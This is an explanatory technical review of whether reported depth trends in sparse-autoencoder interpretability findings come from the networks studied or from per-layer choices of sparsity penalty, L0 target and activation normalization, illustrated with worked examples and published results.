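# Are depth trends in interpretability findings artifacts of per-layer training choices?

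## What a depth trend claims and how a measuring tool could create one

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal activity. Much of it concerns features, the concepts or properties that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is a surname". Researchers who compare the layers of one network often report a depth trend, a systematic change in some measured property of features from the early layers to the late ones. Most commonly, they report that features become more abstract, sparser or more monosemantic (responding to one concept) with depth.

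Most of these reports rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into simpler parts. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for every layer, and each time they choose how large the SAE is and how sparse its output should be. A trend across layers may therefore come from the network being studied or from the SAEs.

### Layers, neurons and superposition

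The networks in question are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, that vector has 768 numbers. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it in two steps. An attention block moves information between positions, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP block computes a weighted sum of the block's inputs, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result to the block's output along a fixed direction.

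Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f(x), most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

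f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is an activation function that sets many entries to zero, and the columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions. Each entry of f(x) is a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for what the SAE learns and "feature" for what the network is supposed to represent. The distinction matters here because every depth trend is a claim about features, while nearly every measurement is of latents.

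Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty S on activity, weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ. The usual measure of the resulting sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Three common designs determine L0 in different ways.

The oldest uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, together with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations. The L1 penalty stands in for a count of active latents because a count gives no gradient to train on. But it also penalizes the size of each activation, so it shrinks them all. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up lowers the penalty without changing the number of active latents or the reconstruction. Trainers usually prevent this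 by holding the length of the decoder's columns constant.

The JumpReLU design that the same paper introduced gives each latent i its own threshold θᵢ, sets anything below it to zero, and penalizes the count directly. Its authors derive the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the threshold. It follows from their formula that a threshold comes to rest where, averaged over tokens that only just reach it,

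2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) = λ

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The left side is the reconstruction error that keeping the borderline activations saves. So λ works as a price per active latent. How many latents are worth that price depends on the activations, and the experimenter learns the L0 only after training.

TopK SAEs don't use λ. They keep the k largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 but not the reconstruction error. The BatchTopK variant instead fixes the average L0 over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU SAEs can also be trained toward a chosen L0 by penalizing the distance from that target, but they can miss it. In experiments that added noise to the encoder, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recorded L0 values of 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, against a target of 256.

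### Two ways of grading an SAE

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 misses a fifth of the variation in the layer's activations. FVU does not measure whether the missing part matters to the network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, FVU drops at the last two layers, even though replacing the activations with their reconstruction damages the model's predictions more there than at any other layer.

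The auto-interpretability score grades individual latents. A language model writes an explanation of a latent from passages on which it is active, and a second model, given only the explanation, predicts when the latent is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions of this score. In simulation, the scorer estimates the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. An explanation that names the right words but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69), compared with 0.60 for simulation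 and 0.59 for detection.

These scores can also be above zero without any learned features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored an untrained SAE with random weights at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and it did markedly worse than trained SAEs but clearly better than zero. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cites work in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values nearly matched fully trained ones on several evaluations. Test items can also leak the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that in stored fuzzing data for 500 latents at one layer of GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the activating examples peaked at the same token position, which makes it possible to score some items from position alone. If any of these effects varies with depth, it will look like a trend in interpretability.

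### The three claims

"More abstract" means late features respond to meaning or context, while early features respond to particular words. "More sparse" means fewer features are active on a given token in late layers, or each feature is active on fewer tokens. "More monosemantic" means a larger share of units in late layers respond to a single concept.

Each claim can refer to several different measurements. Abstraction can be measured by the share of latents tied to a single word, by how well short word patterns predict a latent's activity, or by asking people to label latents. Sparsity may mean L0, the L0 needed to reach a given FVU, or how often individual latents fire. Monosemanticity may be an auto-interpretability score or a human judgment. The raters in *Jumping Ahead* answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether a latent was mostly monosemantic.

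The choice of definition can change the result. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the layers of GPT-2 small with the same L0 (32) and the same dictionary width (32,768 latents). Latents in early layers were the easiest to explain with word patterns, but later layers did better on a test of whether some latent matches a known concept such as sentiment. Paulo and colleagues used a language model to write explanations for SAEs on larger networks, and found that the earliest layers scored lower than the rest. Both teams measured how explainable latents are, but they disagree about the early layers. The networks, SAEs and explanation methods all differed, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

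### A value belongs to a layer and a tool

Write m(ℓ, s) for the value of some measure at layer ℓ with an SAE trained under settings s. A published comparison of an early and a late layer reports the difference between m(late, s_late) and m(early, s_early). That difference splits exactly into two parts:

[m(late, s_early) − m(early, s_early)] + [m(late, s_late) − m(late, s_early)]

The first bracket compares the layers under one set of settings. The second compares two sets of settings at one layer, and it can produce a trend even if the network itself has none.

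The second bracket matters when there is a differing setting, meaning a training or selection choice that varies between layers. Such differences are common. *HalluSAE* (2026), which looks for signs of hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, lists the SAEs it used at all 42 layers, and their L0 ranges from 25 to 42. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and the model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* gives their target L0 in bands: "small" is 10 to 20, "medium" 30 to 60 and "large" 60 to 150. Two layers with SAEs labeled "large" could therefore differ in L0 by a factor of 2.5. The page refers users to a configuration file for the exact figure.

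Using the same hyperparameter values at every layer removes the second bracket but doesn't make the layers comparable, because the first bracket still depends on the values chosen. A uniform setting can have unequal effects on layers whose activations differ. For instance, activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers, which changes the effect of a given λ.

Synthetic data allow a clean demonstration because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained SAEs at a constant L0 of 25 and varied only the spread in how strongly features fire. At high spread, every type of SAE recovered the features less accurately and explained less variance. Two layers of a real network that differed only in this spread would therefore get different scores from identically configured SAEs, even though their features were equally monosemantic.

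Using the same L0 at every layer can affect layers differently. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on toy data built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in pieces of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures, but many stayed correct. If a late layer has more active features per token than an early one, an L0 that suits the early layer will be too low for the late layer and make its latents look polysemantic. It is less clear whether the right L0 changes with depth. The paper examined layers 5 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and its indicators pointed to an L0 of roughly 200 for both, with broad optima.

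A rule for identifying one kind of latent can work better on some SAEs than on others. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for latents that respond to one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the latents it found were at layer 0. The same rule found almost none in a family of SAEs for Llama models, because a conversion step in those SAEs had altered the activations that the rule uses. A second rule, which uses only decoder directions, found 2,872 in one Llama model. This comparison is between SAE families, not layers, but a depth trend could have the same problem wherever activations change shape with depth.

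### Same λ, same L0, same FVU

An experimenter who wants to equalize layers has to decide what to equalize. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the activations at two layers both have a variance of 1, so that reconstruction error equals FVU, and that for L0 of 20 or more, the best attainable FVU is 8/L0 at the early layer and 0.2 + 2/L0 at the late layer. No number of active latents can bring the late layer's FVU below 0.2, and additional ones reduce FVU less there than at the early layer. Training with a penalty on L0 minimizes FVU + λ·L0, which gives an L0 of √(8/λ) at the early layer and √(2/λ) at the late layer.

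| Held equal | Early layer | Late layer | Which layer is sparser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.005 | L0 40, FVU 0.20 | L0 20, FVU 0.30 | Late |
| L0 = 40 | λ 0.005, FVU 0.20 | λ 0.00125, FVU 0.25 | Neither, by construction |
| FVU = 0.25 | λ 0.0078, L0 32 | λ 0.00125, L0 40 | Early |

The two layers are the same in every row. At equal λ, the late layer is twice as sparse as the early layer, because additional latents there soon add more to the sparsity penalty than they remove from the reconstruction error. But at equal FVU, the late layer needs a quarter more latents.

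Each comparison answers a reasonable question. Comparing layers at equal FVU shows how many latents it takes to describe each one to a given accuracy. Comparing them at equal L0 can't support a claim about sparsity, but it is a natural choice for a claim about monosemanticity because L0 affects explainability. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, raising L0 made latents harder to explain with word patterns. In this example, a monosemanticity comparison at equal λ would pair an SAE that has an L0 of 20 with one that has an L0 of 40, and the difference in L0 alone would probably favor the late layer.

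None of the three is neutral. Equal L0 leaves FVU unequal in practice as well as in the table. In Gao and colleagues' sweep of GPT-2 small, normalized error rose with depth until the last two layers. Using equal FVU assumes that good reconstruction means a good dictionary, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that it may not. On their toy data, at an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed-up latents had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features (4.88). Their paper also gives some support for equal λ, since JumpReLU SAEs trained on toy data settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of λ. This would help a comparison between two layers only if the range were wide enough to cover both.

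### Testing for an artifact

A depth trend is an artifact if the tool or its settings produce it without a corresponding change in the network's features. Two tests can help detect such an artifact.

The settings test asks whether the trend vanishes or reverses when researchers equalize the settings across layers or vary them over a range. If late layers look more monosemantic only while their SAEs have a lower L0, and the order flips once the L0 values match, then the settings produced the trend. A trend that vanishes doesn't prove that the layers are alike, however. Equalizing can erase a trend by definition, as it does for L0 in the middle row of the table. The original settings may also have differed for a good reason. If researchers lowered λ at late layers to keep FVU constant, they did so because those layers are harder to reconstruct, which is a fact about the network. A trend that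 survives could still be an artifact of settings that nobody tried to change or of a fault common to all SAEs.

The randomized-network test checks for the same trend in a network that has learned nothing, usually one with the same architecture and random weights. If the same tool finds the trend there, the trend doesn't require learned features and can't by itself be evidence of them. It might still have a different cause in the trained network, since two processes can produce similar curves. A trend that is absent from the random network could also be an artifact. Training changes the scale and distribution of activations as well as the features, and all of these affect an SAE, so an artifact of activation scale could appear only in the trained network.

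## Activation scale and normalization

The same training setting can affect layers differently, most simply because their activations differ in scale. In most transformers, residual stream vectors grow in norm with depth, and the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss doesn't adjust for this.

### How the residual stream grows

Most current language models use a pre-norm design, in which a normalization step rescales the input to each attention or MLP block to a standard length but leaves the residual stream unchanged. The stream's length would grow as √n if n blocks wrote vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, and as n if those vectors all pointed the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be roughly linear in n early in training, when most block outputs point in about the same direction as the token embedding.

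Residual stream norms in trained networks can grow faster than either rule predicts. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and found that the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. Such growth requires later blocks to write longer vectors, and much of it seems to come from the weights. The norms of the attention weights rose at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and MLP blocks in layers 30 to 43 produced exponentially growing outputs even when given random vectors of a standard size. Heimersheim and Turner favor the explanation that normalization makes it hard for a block to cancel something already in the stream but easy to make it relatively small by adding larger vectors. However, norms fell in the later layers of some EleutherAI models.

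More recent measurements also vary between networks. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found growth by a factor of 4.3 across the layers they analyzed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-norm models of 12 to 32 layers and found higher variance at the last layer of the deeper ones. They also associate stronger weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, with lower variance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested weight decay directly by continuing a training run with and without it. The median activation at the token they studied kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate.

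The norm of the stream is weak evidence about its features. As McClendon and colleagues point out, each block reads a normalized input, so its computation depends much more on the vector's direction than on its norm. Multiplying the stream by four halfway through a network, along with everything the later layers write, would leave the predictions practically unchanged. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related adjustment, in which a language model divides the stream by the square root of the number of blocks that have written to it so that its norm stays roughly constant. Two networks could therefore represent the same features with very different norm profiles, and a depth trend that comes from the norm profile alone isn't a trend in features.

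### What rescaling does to the penalty

Suppose that the activations at a late layer are exactly c times those at an early layer. Let D be the matrix of decoder directions, each of length 1. If latent activations f reconstruct x as Df, then cf reconstructs cx equally well in relative terms. (The SAE's biases and thresholds have to grow by c too.) The losses at the late layer are

L1 penalty: ‖cx − D(cf)‖² + λ‖cf‖₁ = c² · [‖x − Df‖² + (λ/c)‖f‖₁]

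L0 penalty: ‖cx − D(cf)‖² + λ‖cf‖₀ = c² · [‖x − Df‖² + (λ/c²)‖f‖₀]

The factor c² in front doesn't change which f is best. Training on the late layer with coefficient λ is therefore the same problem as training on the early layer with λ/c under an L1 penalty, or λ/c² under an L0 penalty, which counts active latents. With the growth that Dhor and Chen measured in GPT-2 small, an unchanged λ would be effectively 4.3 times smaller under L1 and about 18 times smaller under L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the factors would be 1.5 and 2.25.

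A small example shows how activation scale affects sparsity. Suppose a dictionary has five orthogonal directions, so that each latent can be treated separately. A latent with true coefficient x and activation f contributes (x − f)² + λf to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = x − λ/2, so with λ = 0.5 a latent is active only if x exceeds 0.25. If a token's coefficients at an early layer are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, three latents are active. If the coefficients are four times larger at a late layer (4.0, 2.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4), all five are active. With an L0 penalty and the same λ, a latent is active only if x² exceeds λ, so x must exceed about 0.71.

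| Penalty (λ = 0.5) | Early layer: active latents | Early layer: relative error | Late layer: active latents | Late layer: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 16% | 5 | 1.3% |
| L0 | 1 | 33% | 4 | 0.7% |

Relative error here is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. Scale alone has made the late layer look denser and easier to reconstruct. To undo this effect, the experimenter would have to raise λ at the late layer to 2 for the L1 penalty or 8 for the L0 penalty.

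Where norms grow with depth, SAEs trained with one λ on raw activations should show late layers as denser, which is the opposite of the usual claim that features get sparser with depth. A study that still finds sparser features in late layers has found them despite this scale effect. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 makes latents harder to explain with word patterns, so the same artifact would probably also make late latents look less monosemantic. Where norms fall, as in the later layers of some EleutherAI models, both effects reverse.

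TopK SAEs avoid the problem because they have no λ, and multiplying every latent activation by c doesn't change which k are largest. Scaling by c doesn't change FVU either. For the other designs, the equivalence holds for the best possible solution, which a real training run may not reach. At a fixed learning rate, for instance, larger biases take longer to learn. JumpReLU training also has a bandwidth setting, which controls how close to the threshold an activation must be to influence it. That setting would have to scale with c too.

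### Massive activations

Average norms hide a few extreme values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values in one layer's output were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They occurred only in two of the vector's dimensions, and only at the first token and the first period or line break.

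These values are nearly the same for every input, so they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's performance collapsed, but replacing them with their averages did almost no harm.

Massive activations also appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same abrupt start in several model families and traced it to the MLP block of one layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B) and the normalization step before it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in six models from four families, one input channel of that MLP block controls whether a token develops massive activations. Which channels of the residual stream are affected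 depends partly on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds, and no two shared any of their three largest channels.

This matters for normalization because a squared average gives extreme values disproportionate weight. LLaMA2-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions. As a rough estimate, if ordinary activations follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 0.2, an ordinary token has a squared norm of about 360. The squares of the four massive activations add up to about 10 million, so in a sequence of 4,096 tokens they would account for 87% of the mean squared norm.

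Rescaling each layer of this model to a mean squared norm of 1, with every token kept, would make the norms of ordinary tokens about 2.8 times smaller at layers with massive activations than at layer 1, which has none. A constant λ would then penalize ordinary latents more heavily from layer 2 on, by a factor of about 2.8 under an L1 penalty and 8 under an L0 penalty. The middle layers would look sparser than the first, so a correction for scale would create the trend that researchers often report.

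### What normalization removes and leaves

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on rescaled activations. At each site (the residual stream, attention output or MLP output of a given layer), they divided all vectors by one fixed number to make the mean squared norm 1, so that settings such as λ would transfer between layers and sites. After training, they rescaled each SAE's parameters so that it works on raw activations. They also left out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, which removes many massive activations. That wouldn't be enough for Qwen3-4B, which adds no beginning token, so its massive activations fall on whatever word comes first. Nor would it be enough for Mixtral-8x7B, where Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on "and" and "of".

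A close variant, which Lieberum and colleagues credit to Conerly and colleagues (2024), sets the mean norm to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Within one network, d is the same at every layer, so the different target doesn't affect comparisons between layers. Averaging norms instead of squared norms reduces the effect of outliers. In the LLaMA2-7B estimate, massive activations raise the mean norm by only about 5%.

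Rescaling each site by a single number can't correct for a large mean activation. The mean squared norm is the squared length of the mean activation plus the variance around it. An SAE can store the mean in its decoder bias, which adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, so only the variance is traded off against that penalty. If the mean accounts for three quarters of the mean squared norm at a late layer and none of it at an early one, then after rescaling, the varying part is half as long at the late layer as at the early one. The same λ then acts as if it were twice as large at the late layer under an L1 penalty, and four times as large under an L0 penalty.

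This normalization also does not correct for variance that is spread unevenly across directions. For example, two layers might each have ten active, orthogonal features and a total squared norm of 1. Each feature contributes 0.1 to the squared norm at the first layer, while at the second, one feature contributes 0.91 and the other nine contribute 0.01 each. With an L0 penalty of λ = 0.05, an SAE would use ten latents at the first layer and one at the second.

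Gao and colleagues normalized each token's activation vector separately, subtracting the mean of its entries and scaling the result to length 1. This prevents any token from dominating the loss because of its size, which was useful because they trained on passages of only 64 tokens, where first tokens could make up as much as 1/64 of the data. The method discards differences in vector length between tokens, but the network's own blocks discard them too when they normalize their inputs. A direction shared by all tokens remains, because the method subtracts the mean of each vector's entries rather than the average vector over the dataset, and variance remains uneven across directions. Because Gao and colleagues also used TopK SAEs, differences in overall scale can't explain the depth trends they found in GPT-2 small.

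Whitening is the most thorough option. It subtracts the average activation, finds the directions along which activations vary without being correlated (the principal components), and rescales each to a variance of 1. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports better scores on several tests in a standard SAE benchmark, including a 7.3% improvement in sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a known concept. These results concern the quality of individual SAEs, not whether whitening makes layers more comparable. Whitening gives every direction equal weight in the reconstruction error, including directions that may hold mostly noise. If one layer has more of these directions than another, whitening could introduce a new difference between them.

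| Normalization | What it equalizes between layers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One number per site, mean squared norm of 1 | Average squared length | Size of the mean, spread of variance across directions, outlier tokens |
| One number per site, mean norm of √d | Average length | The same, but outliers distort the scale less |
| Length 1 for every token | Length of each token | Shared directions, spread of variance across directions |
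| Whitening | Mean, and variance in every direction | Outlier tokens, amplified noise, how often and how strongly features fire |

A claim about sparsity is supposed to describe how often and how strongly features fire, so a good normalization should preserve differences in both.

### Smaller coefficients for larger activations

Some researchers handle scale by adjusting λ at each layer. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 latents on the output of each attention and MLP block. Because activations were larger in later layers, they used smaller L1 coefficients there.

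With the ordinary loss, this is the wrong direction. If activations double, λ has to double to keep the same balance. Halving it instead makes the effective coefficient a quarter of what it was. A smaller coefficient would be right if the reconstruction error were divided by the squared size of the activations:

‖cx − D(cf)‖² / ‖cx‖² + λ‖cf‖₁ = ‖x − Df‖² / ‖x‖² + (cλ)‖f‖₁

The error term no longer depends on c, while the penalty grows with it, so dividing λ by c restores the balance between them. He and colleagues describe a "vanilla" training pipeline with an L1 constraint and don't mention a normalized error. If they used the ordinary loss, their choice added to the scale effect.

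Their results fit that reading. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, and the L0 of the late MLP dictionaries came close to 128, the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. About 75% of the latents in each dictionary were dead, meaning they almost never fired. The authors suspect their coefficients were too small.

The numbers also match a trivial solution. With almost no sparsity pressure, an SAE can reconstruct any 128-dimensional vector using 256 latents, one for positive values and one for negative values in each dimension, with about 128 active at a time. If 75% of 1,024 latents are dead, 256 remain. This may be a coincidence, and checking would require looking at the learned directions. He and colleagues attribute most of the high L0 to the game, since describing a board takes many features at once. That could well be true, but the late dictionaries had both larger activations and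 smaller coefficients, so their higher L0 isn't good evidence that features get denser with depth.

### Matching latents between layers

Scale also makes it harder to follow a feature from one layer to the next. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs each latent at one layer with exactly one at another, choosing the pairing that minimizes the mean squared difference between their weights. The paper tested the method mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

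Decoder directions in these SAEs have similar lengths at every layer, so they contain no information about scale, but the JumpReLU thresholds do. Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold rises with the norm of the residual stream, as one would expect given that Lieberum and colleagues converted their SAEs back to raw activations. SAE Match includes this information by "folding" each latent's threshold θ into its weights, which doesn't change the SAE's output. It divides the latent's encoder weights and bias by θ, multiplies its decoder direction by θ, and sets the threshold to 1.

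It is less obvious what folding corrects. For two latents a and b with decoder directions of length 1, the squared difference after folding is

‖θₐdₐ − θ_b d_b‖² = θₐ² + θ_b² − 2θₐθ_b (dₐ · d_b)

Every latent appears in exactly one pair, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total in any pairing, and the best pairing is the one that maximizes the sum of θₐθ_b (dₐ · d_b). Multiplying all thresholds at the later layer by c would multiply every term by c, so uniform growth across the layer doesn't change which latents match when only decoder weights are used. Folding affects the matching by giving more weight to latents whose thresholds are high compared with others at the same layer. The full method also uses encoder weights and biases, where overall scale can affect the balance between the terms, but matching with decoder weights alone worked about as well.

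Overall scale affects the size of the matching error. Two latents with identical directions and thresholds of 1 and 1.1 have a squared difference of 0.01. If the thresholds are 10 and 11, the squared difference is 1, although the relative change is the same. Balagansky and colleagues warn that, for this reason, errors are distributed differently at different pairs of layers. A plot of matching error against depth therefore can't show whether features change faster in early or late layers.

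Folded matching had a lower error than unfolded matching, but this is weaker evidence for folding than it looks, because both errors were computed with folded weights and folded matching minimizes that error. Better evidence is that folding improved the labels given by a language model, which compared written descriptions of the paired latents and labeled them as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding also made the activity of one latent in a pair a better predictor of the other's activity.

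Almost no pairs were labeled as having the same meaning in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. For latents at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity to their matches faded gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the poor early matches on uneven L0 values, though they also suggest that early latents may be more polysemantic. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 did improve how well matched latents reconstructed the next layer. But the SAEs at layers 5 to 9 already had nearly equal L0 (68 to 73), so uneven L0 can't easily explain the low scores there.

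The growth of the residual stream is another possible explanation. When the stream's norm is large relative to what each block adds, neighboring layers contain nearly the same vector. Muhtar and colleagues observed that later layers in their models came closer to passing their input through unchanged. SAEs at two such layers train on almost the same data, so their latents should be easier to match. The latents would match because the stream carries earlier content forward. That is a real property of the network, but it would not show that the features each block writes are more alike in late layers than in early ones.

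## Sparsity across depth

Rescaling activations makes the sparsity penalty more comparable across layers, but the claim that "later layers are sparser" is still ambiguous because researchers use "sparse" for at least three properties of a dictionary. The training rule often determines in advance whether a given property can vary between layers.

### L0, firing frequency and latents in use

Besides having a low L0, a dictionary can be sparse in two other ways. Each latent may be active on only a small share of tokens (its firing frequency), or only a small fraction of the dictionary's latents may ever fire (the share of latents in use). All three measures describe the dictionary, not the activity of the network's own neurons.

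Simple arithmetic links L0 to firing frequency. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so

average firing frequency = L0 / dictionary width

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, all with 50 active latents per token (an L0 of 50). In the dictionaries with 32,768 latents, the mean firing frequency must therefore be 0.15% of tokens at every layer. Only the spread around that mean can change, so the median frequency can fall while L0 stays constant. For example, four latents with an L0 of 1 might each fire on 25% of tokens, or one might fire on 85% and the other three on 5% each. The median is five times lower in the second case.

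The share of latents counted as in use depends on how many tokens the experimenter checks. A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has about a 90% chance of being missed in 100,000 tokens, the window that He and colleagues used, but almost no chance of being missed in 10 million.

Researchers also directly control how often latents fire and what share of them are in use. He et al. tuned their training so that about 10% of latents were inactive and fewer than 2% fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall et al. added a penalty on frequent latents, and an aggressive version removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. If their late layers have no such latents, that is a result of the penalty and is weak evidence about the network.

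### What each training rule leaves free to vary

When TopK SAEs use the same k at every layer, L0 is the same at every layer by construction. It can still shift slightly on new data if a fixed threshold replaces the top-k rule after training. He and colleagues chose such a threshold so that 50 latents fire per token on average. On documents eight times longer than the training passages, L0 rose to 55. This rise reflects the difference in text, since neither the network nor the SAE changed.

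Training toward a target L0 has nearly the same effect. McDougall and colleagues used the penalty

λ · (2/T) · (L0 − T)²

where T is the target. Its slope, 4λ(L0 − T)/T, is the price of one more latent, and it shrinks to zero as L0 approaches T. Training should therefore settle above the target, at the point where another latent saves exactly that much reconstruction error. The overshoot contains some information about the layer, while the target contains none.

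With a fixed λ, L0 can vary freely, but it reflects both the scale of the activations and how hard they are to reconstruct. Even after correcting for scale, L0 depends on how soon additional latents stop reducing the error enough to outweigh their sparsity penalty, which depends on how the activations are distributed. *DifFRACT* (2026) studied an image-generating model that processes image and text in separate streams. The scale of its MLP outputs varied about 13-fold across layers, streams and processing steps. Two values of λ, one per stream, gave all 32 dictionaries a similar balance of sparsity and accuracy. No single value worked for both streams, because a low λ made the image dictionaries dense and a high λ left the text dictionaries with large errors. Two layers of a language model could also need different values of λ.

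To compare layers at equal FVU, an experimenter trains several SAEs per layer, plots FVU against L0, and reads off the L0 at a chosen FVU. Which layer needs more latents can depend on the FVU chosen, because the two layers' curves may cross. In the invented example from the first section, the late layer needs more latents than the early one at an FVU of 0.25 (40 against 32), but fewer at an FVU of 0.30 (20 against about 27).

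| Rule applied to every layer | What L0 shows across layers |
|---|---|
| TopK with the same k | Nothing, because it is flat by construction |
| Same target L0 | The target, plus a small overshoot |
| Same λ, raw activations | Scale and difficulty together |
| Same λ, rescaled activations | How soon additional latents stop being worth their price |
| Same FVU | How many latents the layer needs for that accuracy |

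### A free budget across 36 layers

Another option is to give all layers one shared budget and let training divide it. This is possible with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input of one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

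ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers m ≤ ℓ of W(m→ℓ) · a(m)

where a(m) holds the latent activations at layer m, and W(m→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several of these, with 32,768 latents per layer, on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They rescaled every layer's MLP inputs and outputs to the same average norm and dropped tokens with norms more than 20 times the average, nearly all of which were first tokens. These steps remove many of the problems with scale and massive activations.

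The baseline, Per-Layer TopK, keeps the ten strongest latents at each layer, or 360 per token. Its FVU starts at roughly 5–12% in the earliest layers, exceeds 40% in layers 15 to 19, and ends below 4% at layer 36. Cross-Layer TopK also keeps 360 latents per token but picks them from all layers at once. On average, it gives 12 to 14 latents to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16. Layer 36 gets 0.90. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of latents a layer receives correlates with its FVU under the baseline at r = 0.85.

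The benefit is small. Average FVU falls from 27.64% to 27.07%, with larger drops of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19. The last nine layers, which lose most of their budget, all get worse, and the other 27 improve. In tests that trace how the model reaches its predictions, the share of influence passing only through latents rises from 0.577 to 0.617.

Zhuo and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU version that could divide its latents freely. Its allocation peaks at the same layer but ranges from 1.35 to 28.49, so the height of the peak depends heavily on the activation function. The difference in sparsity between this version and Cross-Layer TopK also depends on how sparsity is measured. The JumpReLU version missed its target of 360 active latents and ended at 452, about a quarter more than Cross-Layer TopK. However, 41.2% of its latents were dead, compared with 3.2% for Cross-Layer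 TopK, so its average live latent fired about twice as often.

A version based on BatchTopK could introduce another artifact when it switches to a fixed threshold for each latent after training. Zhuo and colleagues found that these thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents, because they had estimated each threshold only from batches in which its latent fired. L0 fell from 360 to about 289. The profile across layers kept its shape in this case, but if latents in a network's late layers fire less often, this conversion alone could make those layers look sparser.

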